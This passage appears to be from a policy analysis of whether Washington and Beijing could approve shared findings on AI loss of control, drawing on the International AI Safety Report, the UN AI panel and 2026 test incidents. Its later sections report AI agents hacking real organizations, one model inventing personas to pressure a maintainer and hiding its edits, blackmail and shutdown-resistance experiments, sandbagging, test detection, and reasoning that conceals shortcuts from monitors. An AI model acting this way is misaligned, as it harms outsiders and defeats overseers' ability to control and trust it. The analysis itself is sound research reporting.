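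China's nominee in January 2025 was Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and he was still on the July list. Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in the version with a full author list, includes him among 92 names. Zeng is a scientist at a state academy, while both American nominees were government officials, so his presence is weaker evidence of the Chinese government's view than a Commerce Department lawyer's would be of the US government's.

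The Chinese government does not appear to have commented on the report's findings. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, covered the 2026 edition and quoted Bengio and one of the lead writers, but its coverage is not an official position. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference published a separate report in Beijing, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, by Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues. Its many authors include Malcolm Murray, who led a chapter of that year's International AI Safety Report. Beijing's nominee can evidently work on this subject in public and with foreign colleagues, but this does not show that his government would approve text he helped to write.

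### How the wording on loss of control changed

Both editions have a chapter on loss of control. The chapters focus on the active kind, in which AI systems undermine human control, and largely set aside the passive kind, in which people stop supervising systems they have come to rely on.

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | Systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible" |
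| Present systems | "Not capable of undermining human control" | "Early signs of relevant capabilities", but not at levels that would enable loss of control |
| Likelihood | Some experts consider it implausible, some likely, and some a modest risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe | Some consider it implausible, others likely enough to merit attention because it would be so severe |
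| Source of disagreement | Partly the difficulty of interpreting the evidence and extrapolating from it | Different expectations about future capabilities, how systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them |
| Main evidence gaps | Studies of capabilities and misalignment in current systems, analysis of threats, more realistic mathematical models | Detailed threat models, thresholds for requiring safeguards, whether today's behavior would scale up to loss of control |

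The 2026 chapter has the stricter definition, but that edition's executive summary still uses "no clear path to regaining control". An incident could meet the summary's definition but not the chapter's. If a system copied itself to rented servers, its developers might have no clear path to regaining control that afternoon but regain it within a week. Delegates going through the text line by line would probably have caught the inconsistency, because each government would have wanted to know which definition it was agreeing to.

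In 2025, Bengio wrote that experts agreed current systems posed no meaningful risk of active loss of control. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for it, but they no longer attributed this to expert agreement. They also had more experiments to explain. In one, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements when confronted. In others, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models had also become better at recognizing tests and finding loopholes in them, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release.

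The 2025 chapter relied more on theory. Some mathematical models suggest that if a sufficiently capable system pursues goals at all, most of the goals it might learn in training would lead it to resist control, because an overseer can interfere with almost any goal and escaping the overseer makes success more likely. Bengio pointed out that some of these models falsely assume that every way of generalizing from training is equally likely. The 2026 chapter omits this argument, which probably makes the text easier to negotiate, since a delegation can dispute the details of an experiment but could reject the mathematical argument at its first assumption.

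Two other changes would help negotiators. In 2025 the table of worrying capabilities included "scheming". In 2026 the nearest entry is "oversight evasion", which describes behavior without suggesting that the system plots. Both chapters state that they use their terms without assuming anything about consciousness. The 2026 edition also adds the deployment environment as a third factor, alongside a system's capabilities and its tendency to misuse them. This factor covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. Governments have more influence over deployment than over how a model generalizes from its training. That influence also makes the subject sensitive, because a finding about AI in power grids or banks is close to a recommendation.

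The 2025 wording was more informative in two places. It recorded that some experts consider loss of control likely, a position the 2026 chapter no longer reports separately, although nothing in it suggests that those experts changed their minds. The 2025 wording also said that nobody could rule out capabilities sufficient for loss of control within several years if progress were extremely rapid, but that they were unlikely in that time if progress were slower. The 2026 chapter says only that the timeline remains uncertain, although the IPCC's guidance allows conditional findings like the earlier one.

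### What later events have overtaken

The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack. In September, Bengio said that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own and altered their answers to hide the cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

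Several sentences in the February edition now look outdated. One heading in the chapter states that "long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible", and the text below it says that agents "reliably fail on longer tasks". Elsewhere, the edition says that agents can reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. At the doubling rates the UN's AI panel cites, that length grows roughly three- to eightfold in a year.

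The chapter also said that researchers had seen only rudimentary forms of the relevant capabilities, in specific laboratory settings, and that models showing them usually failed in basic ways or got caught. It described combining several such capabilities in the real world as "beyond current systems". By September the UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, had concluded otherwise. In the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". His February report had named the same three factors. OpenAI was still testing the agents, so the chapter's narrower statement, that systems do not consistently show these capabilities in deployment, may still be literally true, but it is no longer very reassuring.

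It is harder to judge the most important sentence, in which Bengio and colleagues told policymakers in February that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". The July incident was not a loss of control by the chapter's definition, because people stopped the agents and regaining control was evidently possible. The UN panel, which uses a looser definition, warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance that the next one could be stopped. Someone could still defend the sentence under the stricter definition, but no government should approve it now without a fresh review.

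Other parts of the chapter still hold, including its description of alignment as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues also wrote that nobody could reliably determine whether today's behavior would scale up to loss of control. The UN panel likewise declined to predict severe loss of control.

### Would approval have made the report better?

The International AI Safety Report can come out quickly because it does not need any government's consent. Writing on the first edition stopped on 5 December 2024, and the report was published 55 days later. In between, OpenAI released test results showing that its new model, o3, performed far better than its predecessors. Bengio, the report's chair, added a note at the front explaining what the results might mean and reminding readers that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written. At the IPCC, the joint review of the second draft alone takes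 longer than 55 days, and the chair could not add his own finding to a summary that governments had approved.

Independence also lets the report keep sentences that governments would probably cut. The 2025 chapter on loss of control says that competition between companies or countries can lead them to accept larger risks to stay ahead. In a bilateral session, both delegations would recognize their own countries in that sentence, much as large emitters did in the figures that governments deleted in 2014. When the United States pulled out in 2026, the report was published without its support. If the text had needed consensus, American officials could have stayed and blocked publication.

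Because governments do not approve the report's text, nobody can tell what any listed government thinks of it. Under line-by-line approval, the US government would have had to object to particular sentences in front of other delegations and the authors. The record might then show whether it disputed the science or only disliked the forum. A later negotiator who wants to hold the US or Chinese government to a finding on loss of control has no approved text to quote.

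A ministry looking for information can learn from a report without its government committing to it, as defenders of independence could argue. But this is less helpful when two rivals each need to know that the other accepts that the problem exists.

The 2026 edition also shows the risk of the two governments approving a finding that soon becomes outdated. In February, the easiest finding on loss of control for both to approve would have been that current systems lack the capabilities to cause it, because this was reassuring, blamed nobody and had the authors' support. Five months later it needed rewriting. Independent scientists could do that without government approval, and the UN panel published its assessment of the incident by 21 September. The two governments would have had to reconvene, and either could have insisted on keeping the old text, as the Soviet Union did with the Geneva report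 in 1959.

It would be safer to leave statements about what current systems can do to independent authors, who can revise them in weeks. The two governments would then approve only a few sentences about the limits of existing methods, which would go out of date more slowly, such as the statement that alignment is an open problem. They could take these sentences from the International AI Safety Report without joining its panel, so Washington would not have to reverse its 2026 decision. But it would have to agree to words from a report it had declined to endorse, and American officials might insist that a group they had helped choose write the same point afresh.

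## The UN scientific panel on AI

The governments that created the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave themselves no power to approve its findings, and the United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026. The panel would otherwise be a natural place to look for a text that both the United States and China approve because, unlike the International AI Safety Report, it belongs to an organization in which both countries have a vote.

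### From an "IPCC for AI" to an independent panel

Early advocates of an "IPCC for AI" disagreed about which parts of the IPCC to copy. In October 2023, Suleyman and colleagues named the IPCC as their inspiration and called for a similarly authoritative global assessment. They wanted a body free of political interference that would begin by only finding facts. Governments approve IPCC reports, but none of the group's design principles gave them a say over the text.

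Pouget and colleagues argued nearly the opposite in August 2024. They warned that a UN process led only by scientists could dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that member states confer. They described IPBES, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity, as a more flexible model, in which governments approve summaries but usually in less detail than at the IPCC. They thought the model of UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee, would work less well for AI because radiation science is fairly stable, while AI changes quickly and affects economic and security interests. They also conceded that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious.

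According to the United Nations, governments committed to creating the panel in September 2024, as part of an agreement on digital cooperation called the Global Digital Compact. They negotiated the panel's design the following year. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in those talks, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his side wanted a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative guidance, and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries, he writes, "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

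In May, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes. The final resolution did not create the council.

Oweke gives one side's account and does not say that anyone asked for line-by-line approval. If the richer countries would not accept even a loose administrative link, they were unlikely to accept approval. He adds that governments widely agreed that technology companies should not influence the panel, and that they also distrusted UN agencies, which compete for mandates and donors' money. They could not agree on detailed operating rules, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own rules. The panel's independence therefore comes partly from principle and partly from that failure to agree.

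### What the resolution lets governments do

Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, sets out the panel's mandate. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Secretary-General recommends 40 experts after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

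The members write one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and can add shorter briefs on particular themes. The resolution does not provide for governments to approve or accept any part of these texts, and it does not require the panel to show governments a draft.

Governments hear the panel's findings at two venues but do not approve them at either. The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days that also includes companies and civil society. The panel's co-chairs also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and listen to members' views.

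Governments have one text to negotiate, a set of "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must hold consultations among governments to agree on these understandings, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. They concern what governments should work on, but a government could propose that they also acknowledge a scientific finding.

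The mandate excludes military AI, and negotiators tightened this limit during drafting. In the June 2025 General Assembly draft, the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Compact's commitments. By the fourth draft, in July, it applied to the panel's own activities. A finding on loss of control could therefore cover a model in a civilian data center but not the same model in a military network.

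### The vote of 12 February 2026

The United States did not demand a recorded vote until the General Assembly was appointing the panel's members. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that China voted in favor.

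The American representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine strategic competition. The UN answers in UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* that the panel does not regulate, set rules or prescribe policy.

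That addresses the charge of regulation but not the charge that AI is outside the UN's remit. The words "as currently constituted" might leave room for a panel with different members or rules, but the second charge would apply to any panel the UN set up. Later that month Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told a summit in New Delhi that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to SpaceDaily.

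Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian member, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. UNRIC gives no reason for Tunisia's abstention.

In the debate, China asked the panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue". Britain asked the members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules.

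The panel's American members are Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and its Chinese members are Haitao Song and Jian Wang. Like all 40 members, they have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. This protects their independence, but it also means that neither government can present their agreement as its own or be held accountable for it.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

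The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. In between, its members met in person once, for three days, and online more than 60 times. They drew on existing research and left wider consultation with outside experts for later. The report covers seven domains, from agriculture to child safety, and has only a few passages on loss of control.

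The panel writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as developers give AI agents more autonomy, and that current oversight cannot manage it adequately, partly because a system may recognize a test and hide what it can do. The panel also describes a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would make loss of control more likely. Making agents behave as intended, preventing them from deceiving evaluators and keeping them controllable are, in the panel's words, "unsolved problems".

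The panel's category of misalignment includes bias and sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them) as well as deception and loss of control. A government could therefore agree that alignment is unsolved while thinking mainly of biased hiring software. A finding meant for the US and Chinese governments would have to name the specific failure, such as loss of control.

The panel's report gives little evidence for its statement that reliable control methods "are lacking". In the governance chapter, the panel makes the weaker claim that these methods "remain underdeveloped" and cites only a 2015 paper on corrigibility, the problem of designing systems that accept correction. That paper is older than any of the AI agents the panel is worried about. The claim may well be right, but an IPCC delegate would have had reason to press the panel for more evidence.

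The panel also cites the International AI Safety Report for its account of alignment, and Yoshua Bengio leads both efforts. Agreement between the two assessments on this subject is therefore not independent confirmation.

#### What the panel leaves open

The panel names seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs and productivity and the danger that terrorists or other private actors will use AI to make biological weapons. Loss of control is not on the list, which the panel offers only as a set of examples. The panel also gives no probability, date or level of confidence for loss of control. A reader cannot tell whether the members thought the evidence was strong enough for a confident conclusion or had no agreed way of expressing their doubts.

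One of Tucker, Dignum and colleagues' main criticisms in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) is that the panel presents a smooth consensus, although its job includes documenting disagreement. They want it to publish its method for reaching conclusions, set out competing views and adopt fixed terms for confidence. They also ask why catastrophic risk gets so much prominence, and note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the best-known members.

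Their criticism of the method is stronger than their criticism of the emphasis, since loss of control takes up little of the report. The method also matters to negotiators. No member had to endorse every point, so nobody outside the panel can tell whether any American or Chinese member disagreed with what the report says about loss of control.

The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027 and says the second Dialogue will meet in New York in May of that year. The thematic briefs planned before the report cover the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work. The panel can depart from this plan, as it did in September when it published its assessment of the July attack by OpenAI's agents.

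### Washington and Beijing in Geneva

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States sent a delegation, although its government had called the Dialogue an overreach five months earlier.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), she spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Richardson, who was in the room, adds in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (2026) that Strickland wanted industry to be a full partner and said companies often understand AI development better than governments do. Neither account describes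 her accepting or disputing anything in the panel's report.

China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and asked for a focus on capacity-building. He also defended countries' right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. The official summary, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), does not mention loss of control or the panel's findings. This omission is weak evidence of Beijing's views on loss of control, because Jia was speaking in a session on the AI divide between countries.

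China came closer to addressing loss of control later in July. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), which China hosts in Shanghai, supported the panel and the Dialogue in "playing their due roles" and called for AI agents to have clearly defined decision-making authority and limits on their behavior. A government can call for such limits without conceding that nobody yet knows how to guarantee them.

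China supports the UN but also backs a separate organization. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and wants to host in Shanghai.

Other governments put other concerns ahead of loss of control. Tanner and colleagues found that in the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The Dialogue's co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* puts AI's promise for development first and the divides in infrastructure, computing power and skills second.

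A summary negotiated by all 193 member states would probably follow these priorities. Delegations with little interest in loss of control might quickly accept a sentence about it, or they might withhold their agreement until they had won wording on access to technology. In that wording, a phrase like Jia's about taking sides would start an argument with the Americans.

### Adding an approval step

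The General Assembly would have to change the panel's mandate for the panel to produce a government-approved summary. Resolution 79/325 allows the Assembly to reconsider the mandate during the review of the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. Members could also propose a new resolution sooner.

They would then have to decide who approves the assessment. The Dialogue is poorly suited to this because it is much shorter than an IPCC approval session and includes companies and campaigners. The Assembly could instead convene all its members in a separate meeting or choose a smaller council.

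Governments would also need time to study drafts. The panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months, not much longer than a single round of government review at the IPCC. An annual schedule could hardly fit both the research and a full government approval process. The Assembly could reduce the burden by asking governments to approve only a single page of findings and leaving the rest to the scientists. The scientists would need the right to reject any change that the evidence did not support, or their promise to take no government instructions would mean little.

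Besides Washington, the richer countries that opposed even a loose link between the panel and governments would have to be persuaded to accept a much closer one. After the February vote, both the European Union and Britain called the panel's independence essential to its legitimacy. Developing countries might be easier to persuade, since they had wanted more involvement from the start. China's position on approval is unknown.

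The "common understandings" due in 2027 would be a quicker route, because governments could use them to acknowledge a finding on control without changing the panel's mandate. They would then be politically endorsing a text they had not approved, which would risk the kind of dispute over which verb to use that occupied the climate conference in Katowice. The chance may not come again soon, since the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, as participants noted in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize.

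#### A text without the United States

The February vote shows that the Assembly can act over American objections. If the Assembly gave the panel an approval procedure and then passed a finding on loss of control by majority vote, China and more than a hundred other governments could be on record as accepting the finding. Regulators elsewhere could cite it, and a later American administration could accept it too.

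But the text would lack the approval of the US government, which has authority over most of the computing power involved. According to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.

China's vote would also be hard to interpret. Beijing would give up little by approving the sentence while the United States refused, because nobody could expect the two to act on it together, and its approval would isolate Washington. American officials could cite the vote as proof that the UN was trying to govern AI by majority, and they would then have more reason to reject the same sentence if it came up in bilateral talks.

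Washington and Beijing would probably have to agree on a finding before the UN took it up. Participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much without US–China cooperation on specific issues. One issue they suggested was incidents involving models with downloadable weights.

The American position leaves a small opening for coordination. In June 2026 a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026). A record of what AI systems have already done would fit that description better than a forecast.

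## Failures of control already observed in tests and incidents

Between July and October 2026, four American AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or organizations during tests. These cases are the closest thing yet to a record of harms that Washington might be willing to coordinate on. A joint assessment could also cite laboratory experiments and work from Chinese institutions, which are less dramatic but often easier for a rival government to check.

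### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. In August it found a fourth case that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of what models wrote and did, and found nothing else as severe.

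All four incidents happened in exercises where a model has to break into a fictional network and retrieve hidden data. The same outside partner built all the exercises. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did | What it made of its surroundings |
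|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly called the internet a simulation, despite clear evidence against this |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
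| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organizations' accounts | Took the internet for a complete replica, then realized its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude kept writing that its targets were simulated. By September, the company had withdrawn that explanation and conceded that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. It now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning that favors evidence for continuing, and recklessness in pursuing a task.

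Most of the evidence for biased reasoning comes from Mythos 5. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model the same computer outputs one at a time, without the rest of the task, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. They also restarted the original run from chosen points, with edits that made the real internet easier to recognize. Mythos 5 then acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Studies of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that it was less sure it was in a simulation than it wrote.

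The research model decided to stop, but it continued in most replays, so that decision is less reassuring than it looks. Opus 4.7 was easier to deter, and went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in these incidents, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. It could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training. If governments had approved a finding on these incidents in August, they would probably have approved the explanation that Anthropic abandoned in September.

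### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a worse case in its own tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July, 43 of them with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the agents could reach outsiders without having to escape from a closed environment.

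In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer, one of the volunteers who look after such projects, to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. But UK AISI judged that in several cases the attempt failed only because people were vigilant.

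This incident differs from Anthropic's four in both concealment and coordination. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. Another time, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen Claude manipulate real people in this way.

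UK AISI thinks the agent was simply trying to finish its task. In some runs the instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution, which may have pushed the agent towards more extreme methods. That cannot fully explain its behavior, because the agent also overstepped in runs where it had what it needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's actions affected real people and organizations in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

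#### Did Mythos 5 know that its targets were real?

Two teams tried to answer this by replaying the worst run with simulated responses in place of the real internet. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's team (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) took the summary the model had written of its work just before submitting the malicious code. Models write such summaries periodically during long tasks and then continue from them. The team edited the summary in up to 16 places to suggest, or state outright, that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

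Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Yet after about four edits, it usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. When the researchers then added a section headed "do not attack", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Of the other six models they compared, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

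Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% after researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of momentum.

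Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the run when the main part of the attack was about to begin, so timing may explain much of the difference. But the edits also differed, since one team changed the facts in a summary and the other, in its early replays, changed the model's own reasoning. Careful assessors could report that warnings sometimes work early and rarely work late, but they could not yet explain why.

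Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every invalid argument they recorded supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the task to continue. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, but they lack the training information needed to confirm it.

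Both investigations depend heavily on what models write about themselves, and both cover only hacking exercises. Many readers will ask whether the behavior of a model told to hack, with its filters off, is evidence of how it would behave in other uses. Anthropic considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use.

In a smaller case, an agent affected outsiders during a test that wasn't a hacking exercise. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October, and the police called the delay unacceptable. The company had let a small model act on live pages, so a joint assessment should count the case as poor containment, not as evidence that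 the model resisted control.

### Other companies, and who could check the incidents

OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment before the attack on Hugging Face in July. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). These cases matter to an assessment mainly because they show that the problem is not confined to one developer. However, some agents had to break out of a closed environment, while others used a connection that their testers had left open. Treating the two as the same would make containment look weaker than it was.

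Private companies hold most of the raw evidence. Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript from its own incidents, so officials in Beijing can read the model's reasoning and judge whether it ignored the signs. It has also given METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI, access to other transcripts and to its employees. A small number of researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic may read the unredacted transcripts from the British incident, and a larger group may read redacted ones. UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

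None of this gives China an independent check. Its scientists could find mistakes in a transcript, but they could not rerun Mythos 5 with its filters off unless Anthropic let them. They would also have to trust that the published record was complete. The US government could more easily ask an American company for its records, but under a voluntary arrangement the company would decide what to hand over.

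A review by METR would help with the first problem because it comes from outside the developer, but Chinese officials might not accept an American nonprofit as neutral. Unlike the Soviet seismologists of 1958, these officials would have no records of their own to compare with the review, except where an agent left public traces.

### Experiments on deception and shutdown

Incidents show that something can happen but provide little evidence of how often. To find out whether their incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a target the model was allowed to attack. Every run began with a summary of failed attempts, similar to the one in the original incident. The researchers recorded whether the model targeted outsiders and, in the final stage, tried to deliver malicious code to them.

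| Model | Developer | Runs in which it attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The zeros mean different things. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 often reached the length limit, so longer runs might have produced a higher figure.

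Anthropic ran its own simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so in roughly 30%. The 30% for Mythos 5.1 is far higher than the institute's 0.3%, but the two figures come from different scenarios and use different definitions of harm. Anyone who wanted to put a single rate in a joint finding would first have to justify choosing one of them.

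Researchers had seen milder versions of such behavior in 2025. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models control of email at a fictional company. Each model received information that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and China's DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%. The scenario left the models few other ways to pursue their goals, so these figures don't describe how they behave in ordinary office work.

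Shutdown experiments need even more care. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown even when their instructions told them not to. The interference rate reached 97% in one condition.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that an earlier version of this experiment gave models two conflicting orders. In their tests, resistance disappeared once the instructions said that shutdown took priority over the task. Schlatter and colleagues later found resistance under clearer instructions too, but the rate still varied greatly with the wording. An assessment can safely say that some models have interfered with shutdown to finish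 a task, but the evidence that they wanted to survive is much weaker.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage by the four models tested. In an account of earlier results on three Anthropic models, UK AISI warned that its method could miss sabotage by a sophisticated model, which might attempt it only when confident of success. Null results like these belong in a joint assessment because a skeptical delegation would find them, and the scientists would lose credibility on everything else if they had left them out.

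### When models suspect a test or stop explaining themselves

The results of all these experiments apply outside tests only if models behave the same way there. Lynch and colleagues found evidence that they may not. In one version of their experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 7% of those in which it wrote that it was a test.

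Järviniemi and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2026. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test while working in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models attacked much less but raised that possibility far more often. The institute therefore cannot say whether the attack rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 because the newer model is safer or because it is better at detecting tests.

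The suspicion can also distort results in the opposite direction, because a model that treats the whole environment as fake may attack more freely when no real victim appears to be at risk. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's output correctly described the responses it was getting as fabricated. Its 32% attack rate could therefore be higher than it would be on the real internet. The attacks were still outside its instructions, and Mythos 5 had already called a real person simulated and gone ahead.

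Investigators noticed most of this by reading the models' written reasoning, which is becoming a less dependable source. In a separate study, UK AISI examined cases where models were already carrying out sabotage and compared their reasoning with what they told the user. The two did not match in 65% of cases for Claude Mythos Preview and 5–8% for two other Claude models, and the institute did not know why the models differed. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

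Google found one way developers can make this worse. Models in training sometimes take shortcuts, such as satisfying a grader without solving the problem. Google's penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its work. To estimate the effect, Google studied a small training run that was not used for any released model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs in the solutions, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

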